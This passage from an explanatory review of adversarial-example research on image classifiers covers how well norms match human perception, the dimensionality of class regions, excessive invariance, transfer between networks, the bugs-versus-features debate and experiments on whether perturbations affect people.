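| Panda | Red values of 288 pixels; all three colours of 96 pixels | Change per value | 57.5; 31 |

The last two rows show that no norm in the family researchers use fully captures what people notice. Each row compares two ways of changing 288 numbers by equal amounts, and these norms depend only on the size of the changes, not on where in the picture they are. People pay attention to eyes, so they noticed changes there sooner.

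Three alternatives also failed: a standard measure of image quality, a measure of how far brightness values have to move, and the distance between two images in a network's last hidden layer. The best approximation was the 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes. By contrast, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared norms and image-quality measures with viewers' scores for adversarial images, and concluded that the quality measures are a solid substitute. Scoring an image is a different task from spotting the first visible change, which may account for some of the disagreement.

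The macaw result also shows that people can notice a change to an image without changing the label they give it. A Euclidean length of 1,049, spread over the photograph's 268,203 numbers, is only about two brightness levels per number. People who can look back at the original therefore notice some attacks well below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight levels, even though the faint grain they see doesn't change what the photograph shows.

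Norms can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation can be a very large change under a norm although people hardly see it. Attacks held to the same limit under a norm can differ in visibility too. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studied attacks on ImageNet photographs with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Capping the change to any one value at 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 85.5%, but it reduced the median perceptual distance, as estimated by a neural network, by about two-thirds.

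The middle version is well supported, but it explains little about why networks are vulnerable. Networks fail on changes that are tiny by any of these measures, so a better measure would not eliminate the failures. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) similarly concludes that no norm can capture how well people detect a change, because that depends on the image, but that tests with small norms remain a reasonable starting point.

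### The size of a network's classes

In a detailed 2026 account, proponents of the strong version define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. The manifold for "cat" contains photographs of cats and anything else the network confidently classifies as a cat.

To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, p:

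xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · ∇ₓ log p(xₜ))

Here α is the step size and "clip" keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The search stops when p passes a threshold, which was 80% for ImageNet. Up to a million runs of this search give a cloud of points, and two methods estimate how many dimensions the cloud has.

The participation ratio uses the variances of the cloud, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, along its main directions:

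(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance, but about 1.2 if one of them has 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest. The other method divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that this ratio is at most m is 1 − m^(−d), so the median is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. This method underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited.

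For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 to 20 for natural photographs of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, it was more than 130,000 of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The estimate was similar, about 135,000, for CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a written description. The samples from CLIP looked like noise, and the search even found noise images that CLIP confidently matched to a string of random letters.

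The proponents call this "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension had ten distinguishable steps, 20 dimensions would allow 10²⁰ different images and 3,060 would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. They argue that the region a network classifies as "cat" fills so much of the space that every photograph of a dog lies close to it.

They illustrate this by treating the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

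(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is a typical radius, the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, it gives a distance of about 22.6. With d = 3,060, it gives only 1.4.

The account predicts that the perceptual manifolds of more robust networks should have fewer dimensions and lie further from other images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. For the most robust ones, the participation ratio fell to about 250, and the average squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Almost all the samples still looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The researchers found the same trends on ImageNet, and concluded that networks cannot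 become robust until their classes have as few dimensions as human ones.

### Whether high dimension causes the errors

The second term of the distance formula is a problem for the explanation. An ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions comes within 1.4 of a typical point only if its radius is at least about 22.6. If its radius is 5, the distance is 17.6. An ellipsoid with the same radius but only 20 dimensions is not much farther away, at a distance of 22.6. A set that extends in nearly every dimension can therefore still be far from a typical point if it is narrow.

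The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set contains every image it confidently classifies as a cat, while the human set contains only photographs of cats. People also recognise cats in drawings, grainy pictures and photographs with every pixel slightly altered. Since they tolerate small changes in all 3,072 directions, the full set of images they would call a cat has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense.

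This objection affects the two estimates differently. The nearest-neighbour method uses only short distances, so even faint noise can raise its estimate sharply. The participation ratio depends on where most of the variance lies. If photographs have a ratio of 10, adding noise with a tenth of their total variance raises it only to about 12. But a critic who surrounded recognisable objects with strong noise got about 250 from both methods. That is close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks, so a fairer comparison might remove most of the gap in dimension for those networks.

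Starting from noise may inflate the figure for networks. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and each search stops as soon as the network is confident. A small change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the final image keeps nearly all of its original noise, and the cloud of final images keeps nearly all of its dimensions. A robust network requires a much larger change, which leaves less of the noise. The sampling method could therefore produce at least part of the link between robustness and low dimension. The same critic started from plain-coloured images and got a participation ratio of about 3, perhaps because three numbers specify a colour.

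Earlier work by Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, offers a partial reply. It estimated the dimension without building a cloud of samples. The method relies on the fact that two flat sets chosen at random usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a room, for example, a line and a plane almost always meet if both extend far enough, but two lines almost never do. The researchers took random slices of image space through a training image from another class and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices with far fewer than 72 dimensions were not always enough, but the number needed was small enough to put every class above 3,000 dimensions. Taking the starting images from a different source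 made no difference.

This supports the high dimension figures more than it supports the explanation. Fort and colleagues' method measures how wide a class region looks from the starting image, so closer regions get higher figures. A high "dimension" therefore partly means that the region is nearby, and that closeness is what the strong version of the view is supposed to explain.

They also found the opposite trends. Networks with higher-dimensional classes were more resistant to random noise, blur and similar defects, and wider networks and larger training sets both raised the dimension. Both sets of results can be right, because resisting such defects is different from resisting attacks. But training on randomly shuffled labels lowered the dimension even though the resulting classes meant nothing to a person, so low dimension doesn't guarantee that a network groups images as people do.

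The distances measured in 2026 raise a further difficulty. For the most robust networks, a squared distance of 600 is a Euclidean distance of about 24, and searches that started from photographs had to go almost as far. A max-norm attack limited to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74, yet it still fools these networks on roughly a quarter of images. An attacker only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, which can be close even when the regions where the network is confident of a particular class are far away.

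Finally, the trend across the 18 networks is a correlation. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which could lower the measured dimension and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. None of them was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. An experiment that lowered it directly, as the curvature penalty lowered curvature, would be a much better test.

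A broader comparison also gives the strong version little support. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 ImageNet networks on 105 tests, many of which measure how closely a network resembles human or animal vision. They attacked the networks with budgets of up to 1/255. At the smallest budget, average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour explained 6%. At the largest budget, neither relationship was statistically significant. Some individual tests, especially those of texture processing, predicted robustness better. If a mismatch with people causes adversarial examples, it is probably a specific one that general measures of similarity mostly miss.

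### Changes that people see and networks ignore

Networks also make the opposite mistake, called excessive invariance, of giving the same answer to images that people would put in different classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that keeps all the information in an image, so they could run it backwards. The classifier uses some of the numbers at the end of the network as logits and ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and computed the image that would produce this combination.

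The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The effect was not limited to weak or unusual networks, since this network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18's, and a gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

With no limit on the size of a change, the two kinds of mistake differ only in which image you start from. Suppose a combined image looks like a dog but has the logits of a cat picture. The network has ignored a change that matters if you start from the cat picture, or reacted to one that doesn't if you start from the dog picture. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They proposed training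 a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and penalising the main network when the second one succeeds.

If a network is trained to ignore all changes up to a fixed size, preventing one of the two mistakes can cause the other. Goodfellow's harmless noise on MNIST has a Euclidean length of 4.8, but the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart, so a network that ignores every change up to the length of the noise has to give them the same label. A network trained with a limit below 2.83 does not have to, but the noise may still fool it.

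Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the max norm has the same problem. They altered MNIST digits to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than a fixed budget, and had 40 people label the results. A change succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.4, an automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits, and one of the researchers succeeded on 88% by editing digits by hand. This undermines Goodfellow's case for the max norm, which relied on digits of different classes in the dataset being at least 0.76 apart. People can also read digits in images outside the dataset, and some of those images are closer together than that.

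They then tested networks on images that had been altered so that people gave them a new label. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. The exact figures are uncertain because relatively few alterations of this size changed people's labels, but agreement also fell steadily as networks were trained against larger perturbations.

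The clearest case is a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, the match was 12%. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong whenever the change has turned one digit into another.

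A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a measure perfect if it places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a measure, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one labelled example per class to make no mistakes. But an attack budget only has to exclude changes that alter the label, so a measure that falls short of this demanding standard could still be much better than a norm.

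Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal excessive invariance, because a dataset may contain patterns that are too robust as well as ones that are not robust enough. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Small changes to an image hardly affect that number, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

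The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. The usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is much smaller, though Bartoldson and colleagues found that even changes within it can alter the correct label. Some defences aim to resist changes of 32/255. Tramèr's group cites *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) as evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10.

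Larger photographs will have the same problem if they contain small objects, because an attacker can replace such an object without changing many pixels. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of that size is invisible, but a network that kept the same label under every change of that size would also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

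## Whether the errors belong to one model or to the data

A perturbation that fools a network may work because of a quirk in that network's weights, or because it alters a pattern that any network trained on similar images would use. Researchers have called such quirks "bugs" and such patterns "features" since the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. A third possibility, between these two, is that a pattern exists only in the training images, so every network trained on them learns it even though it does not hold for new images.

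The usual test is transfer, and the explanations discussed so far make different predictions about it:

| Explanation | Transfer it predicts | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training sample | Little between networks trained on different images | Frequent transfer between such networks |
| Similar linear weights | Much, often to the same wrong label, even between deep networks and linear classifiers | Little transfer, or no agreement on the wrong label |
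| Shared non-robust features | More between networks that learn more of the same patterns | Perturbations that transfer but teach a new network nothing about clean images |
| Shared arrangement of overlapping features | More between networks whose features overlap in similar ways | Frequent transfer between networks with different overlaps |
| High dimension alone | None in particular, since it does not say which direction an attack will take | No result about transfer |

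A perturbation that fools one linear classifier fools another more easily when their weights are similar. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two classifiers' weights, and suppose an image is equally far from both decision boundaries. A perturbation in the direction of the first classifier's weights that is just long enough to fool it must be 1/c times as long to fool the second. If c is 0.6, that is 1.67 times as long. Unrelated weights in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the perturbation would have to be about 50 times as long.

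### Early transfer experiments

Szegedy and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation by splitting MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different widths on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they found the smallest perturbation of each test digit that fooled it, then tested these perturbations and enlarged versions of them on the other two networks.

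| Errors on perturbed test digits | Perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel | Perturbations enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made for a network trained on the same half | 6.3% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Made for a network trained on the other half | 5.1% to 8.2% | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The enlarged perturbations fooled networks trained on different digits at least eight times as often as noise did, so quirks of the training sample cannot explain all the transfer. But they fooled networks trained on the same digits almost every time, so the sample mattered too. The linear calculation would predict the sharp rise after a moderate enlargement if the networks' sensitive directions were similar but not identical.

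Szegedy's group also found that adversarial examples transfer between very different models. Perturbations made for a linear classifier, averaging 0.14 per pixel, caused two networks with hidden layers to misclassify 48% and 47% of training digits. Random noise twice that size caused errors on only about 5%.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Their results support this: when their maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Their strongly nonlinear radial-basis network agreed with the maxout network less often, 54.3% of the time, but still more than the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine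 wrong digits.

The radial-basis network's 53.6% agreement with the softmax classifier is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues took it as a sign that the radial-basis network is also partly linear, but the models could agree just because some digits resemble each other. Almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a slightly damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

When models agree on the same wrong label, that is still better evidence that they share a sensitive direction than a high error rate is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a perturbation of 16/255 may make many models fail just by degrading the picture, even if they share no such direction.

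*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared ordinary attacks, which change an image's pixels, with attacks that change the numbers inside a network. The pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers, but the internal attacks transferred little or not at all. Networks can therefore respond to the same patterns in an image while encoding them differently. This fits the theory of Stevinson and colleagues, in which rotating all of a network's internal directions leaves the best attack on its input unchanged.

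*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made for adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks than those made for ordinary ones. It suggests that adversarially trained networks rely more on whole objects, which other networks also use, and less on local textures. This explanation has weaker support than the transfer result, because it is based on inspecting which parts of an image influenced each network.

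### Nakkiran's counterexamples

Transfer is common, but an attacker can avoid it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target of his attack, along with ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the target network's loss for the attacker's chosen label t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

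L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks,

where f is the target network, fᵢ is one of the others and y is the true label. The second term is small only if the other networks still recognise the image. He then tested the results on new networks that had played no part in the attack.

He also repeated the fixed-shift experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learns from images perturbed towards the next class on the list and labelled as that class. The last two columns show how often this network gave clean test images their correct label and how often it gave them the next label on the list.

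| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Correct label after training on the results | Shifted label after training on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

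Nearly every image therefore has bugs within the usual max-norm budget, as well as perturbations that also fool other networks. The new network also learned nothing useful about clean images from the perturbations that did not transfer. It learned the visible patterns instead, so it gave most images the shifted label.

The ordinary max-norm attack also gave a weaker result than the original experiment. Ilyas and colleagues, using a Euclidean budget of 0.5, had found that the new network gave the correct label far more often than the shifted one, but in Nakkiran's version the shifted label was more common. The network still learned something true from the perturbations, since 23.7% is well above the 10% expected from guessing. But whether a network relies more on these patterns than on visible ones depends on the attack.

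Nakkiran also built a problem in which, he argues, the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black (−1) or white (1), apart from pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. It then failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. This is ordinary overfitting, and it shows that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features to learn.

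### The 2019 discussion

Nakkiran's article was one of six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues that the online journal Distill published with replies. Nobody reported a failed replication, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the experiments with mislabelled images.

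In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that removing the bugs would not make networks robust, because attackers could still alter useful patterns. They welcomed Nakkiran's result as further evidence that transfer is linked to features. Nakkiran's images neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful, which fitted the trend the group had already found across network designs.

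Nakkiran's result also helped Engstrom and colleagues answer Wallace, who had argued that the new network simply recovers the old one from its labels. In one demonstration, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the labels in Nakkiran's set also match the first network's answers, yet a network trained on that set learns almost nothing about clean images. So besides having matching labels, the training images must contain patterns that a new network can learn and that help it classify clean images.

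Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when conditions change. The original group agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes a model should withstand. Reiichiro Nakano found that adversarially trained networks are better at transferring the style of one picture to another. This suggests that their features are closer to what people see, but it provides little evidence about where bugs come from.

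Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker could exploit the shared patterns by altering a company's training images, even without changing their labels. If the attacker perturbed each image slightly towards the next class on the list of classes, a network trained on those images could learn to associate that class's faint patterns with the wrong label. Nakkiran calculated from the original results that such a network would classify 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images as the previous class on the list, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

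### Networks trained without labels

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a truly useful pattern should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

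They made "robust" and "non-robust" training images by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised networks as the filter. After training a network on these images, they added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for robust images was at least 0.79 with every method. For non-robust images, it fell to 0.31 with the worst. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

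| Training method | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, not real features. But this test can miss faint patterns. A non-robust image might show a truck with a slight perturbation that makes a supervised network classify it as a frog. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn the frog pattern, even if the pattern is real, because the truck is much more prominent.

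Li and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment in the opposite direction. They started from random noise and altered it until a contrastive network responded to it as it would to a real photograph. A new contrastive network trained on the resulting images reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised network trained on them reached only 18.7%. The supervised network had labels, and the images contained no prominent picture for it to learn instead, so this is better evidence that different kinds of training pick up different patterns.

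Perturbations followed the same divide, transferring well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. But some of the failure to transfer comes from what the attack tries to disrupt. An attack on the contrastive training objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on classification reduced it to 0.8%. When the researchers simplified the contrastive objective so that the attack only moved the network's output for the perturbed image away from its output for the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

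These results narrow the claim that the errors belong to the data, because the patterns an attacker can exploit also depend on what the network learns to do with the images.

### How many attacks are bugs

Nakkiran had shown that an attacker can find bugs, but not how often ordinary attacks do. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities for each class. For an image x with label y that an attack turns into x′ with label t, their score is

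D(p(x), p(x′)) ÷ the average D between clean images of classes y and t.

Here p is the averaged list of probabilities, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the lists for clean images of cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart. If an attack makes the original network call a cat a dog but moves the copies' probabilities by only 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the attack is probably a bug. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' probabilities about as much as replacing a real cat with a real dog would.

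The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10:

| Training of the attacked network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | | |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | | |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | | |
| Adversarial | | | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

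Bugs make up most of the successful attacks on an ordinary network at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual one. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them for nearly every image, but a gradient attack uses its whole budget, and when that budget is larger it mostly alters patterns that the copies share. The percentage counted as bugs also depends on the cut-off score. At 1/255, only 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous scale.

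Two checks support the score. In the test described earlier, random crops and similar changes usually restored the true label of images designed not to transfer, but 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label. The second check confirmed Nakkiran's result. A new network trained on the non-transferring images scored only 11.3% on clean images when the labels were random and 7.8% when they were shifted by a fixed amount.

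Sharpness-aware training can remove many of a network's bugs while leaving its features just as fragile. It searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. For perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The smallest change that altered the shared patterns enough to fool the network averaged 0.013 per pixel with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

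Adversarial training helped with both. At a perturbation size of 3/255, bugs fooled the ordinary network on more than a third of test images, while the adversarially trained network was still 83.2% accurate under attacks of every kind. But at 8/255, bugs still made up over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network.

### Why "robust" images do not make a robust network

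Crawford and colleagues used the same score to study the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues, which were supposed to contain only robust features. A network trained normally on these images had 2.0% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had already found a similar weakness. They concluded that the data could not be the only source of vulnerability, because training on robust features alone did not produce a robust network.

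If the remaining vulnerability came from bugs, most successful attacks on this network should have failed to affect its copies. Only 9.6% scored below 0.10 at 8/255, so most of them altered patterns that the copies shared. Crawford and colleagues then used the network as a filter to make a second set of "robust" images. These looked much more like the non-robust images than like the first robust set. They concluded that non-robust features had survived the filtering, probably because networks build robust features by combining many non-robust ones. Ordinary training on the filtered images can then use the non-robust ones separately.

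This explains the low robust accuracy better than bugs do, but it does not prove that the fragile patterns exist in natural photographs. The filtering could have added patterns that the original photographs lacked, and all the copies would have learned them because they trained on the same filtered images.

### What would settle the dispute

The score has the same weakness in general because the copies differ only in their random starting points. A pattern they share could come from the data, from accidents in the training sample or from the training method. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, one perturbation fools every network that training can produce from the same points, even if the points are labeled at random. Networks can therefore share a vulnerability that reflects nothing true about new images.

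Accidents of the training sample cannot fully explain ordinary attacks, because the new network in the fixed-shift experiment did well on images that neither network had trained on. The experiment does not show how many of the smallest successful perturbations depend on the sample, or how much the training method contributes to the shared patterns.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers would find the smallest perturbation that fools a network on each image, then test it on networks with different starting weights, training images, designs or training methods. They would also train new networks on the perturbed images, with every label shifted by the same amount, and test them on clean images. If most perturbations failed on networks trained on different images, but fewer failed as the training sets grew, overfitting would be the main cause. If they still worked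 after the training images changed but failed whenever the training method changed, the method would be a major cause. The case for features in the data would be strongest if the perturbations worked after every change and networks trained on the perturbed images could still recognise clean ones.

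## Whether people are affected by the same perturbations

If some of the patterns that attackers exploit belong to the data, people might respond to them too. Goodfellow argued in a 2015 article for KDnuggets that they don't. The last myth he listed was that nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. He admitted that we have no access to our brains' "weights", but reasoned that because perturbations made for one model also fool others, adversarial examples would be optical illusions for us if our brains made the same kind of mistake.

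Perturbations often fail to transfer even between networks of the same design, so the argument is wrong to assume that they transfer to every system that makes the same kind of mistake. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that such a failure doesn't mean that two networks work in fundamentally different ways. A failure to transfer to people doesn't prove that human vision works in a fundamentally different way from a network either.

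Goodfellow also assumed that people would notice if a perturbation affected them. The panda example is a poor test of this. An ordinary image file cannot store its perturbation, so readers of his article saw an unaltered photograph. People also cannot tell by looking that a perturbation has made them slightly more likely to answer "cat". Researchers have to count many people's choices to detect such an effect.

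Even then, the comparison with networks is uneven, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient and use it to design a perturbation, but cannot do this for a person. Experiments on human judgement therefore use perturbations made for networks, and the fair comparison is with a network that the attacker also cannot access.

### A glimpse of a photograph

Three years after his article, Goodfellow helped run such an experiment. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels. People could see these changes, but they generally didn't affect what an unhurried viewer thought the picture showed.

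The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted their processing of the image. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Any visible change can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed photographs with only the perturbation turned upside down. The upright perturbations fooled two networks that had not been used to create them 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

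People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong labels. The researchers might show an aeroplane, perturbed by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of labels, people chose the label the image had been perturbed towards more than half the time. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear in quick answers but no longer statistically significant in the slowest third of answers.

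The increase in errors is harder to interpret, because an upright perturbation lines up with the object in the photograph and may hide important details that an inverted one leaves visible. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with inverted ones. They concede that some of the original effect may have come from hidden details.

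Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with enough time to look mostly resist these attacks. The brain has many feedback connections, which their networks lacked, and these may correct a mistaken first impression, which would make people more robust than the networks. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to attacks designed for a brain with feedback, but attacks designed for networks without feedback may not transfer to them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

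It is also difficult to define a mistake for unhurried viewers. If the correct label is whatever people say it is, no image can fool them. The researchers avoided this problem by treating the original photograph's label as correct and assuming that a small perturbation would not change it. They could check this assumption for hurried viewers by asking people to look for longer, but for unhurried viewers they would need a better standard than human judgement.

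### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told about 1,800 online participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly. Most of the eight experiments asked participants to guess the machine's labels. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which look meaningless to people, but three experiments used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface.

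The results looked impressive because the paper mostly reported how many people did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often people actually chose the network's label:

| Pictures | People who did better than chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
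| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as doing better than chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. About 45% of people choosing labels at random would have met that standard. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on at least half the pictures.

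Agreement also depended on which wrong labels people were offered. Dujmović and colleagues asked 200 people to choose among four labels for ten of the fooling images. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, but people could equally see it as a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

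The researchers chose those alternatives to be tempting, which lowers agreement, just as choosing them at random raises it. But the network had been more than 99% confident in "volcano" even with all 999 other labels available, whereas people could see a resemblance that fitted several labels.

People can also guess the label a network chose without making the same mistake themselves. Zhou and Firestone compared the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog, which nobody takes for a real dog. A network's output cannot show that difference, because it is only a choice of label. They tested visible alterations and doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture. They suggested that people may miss such small changes because their eyesight is limited, rather than because they classify objects differently. However, eyesight cannot explain the whole difference, because networks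 also fail on objects with altered colours or at unusual angles, and people can see those changes clearly.

### Small changes and unlimited time

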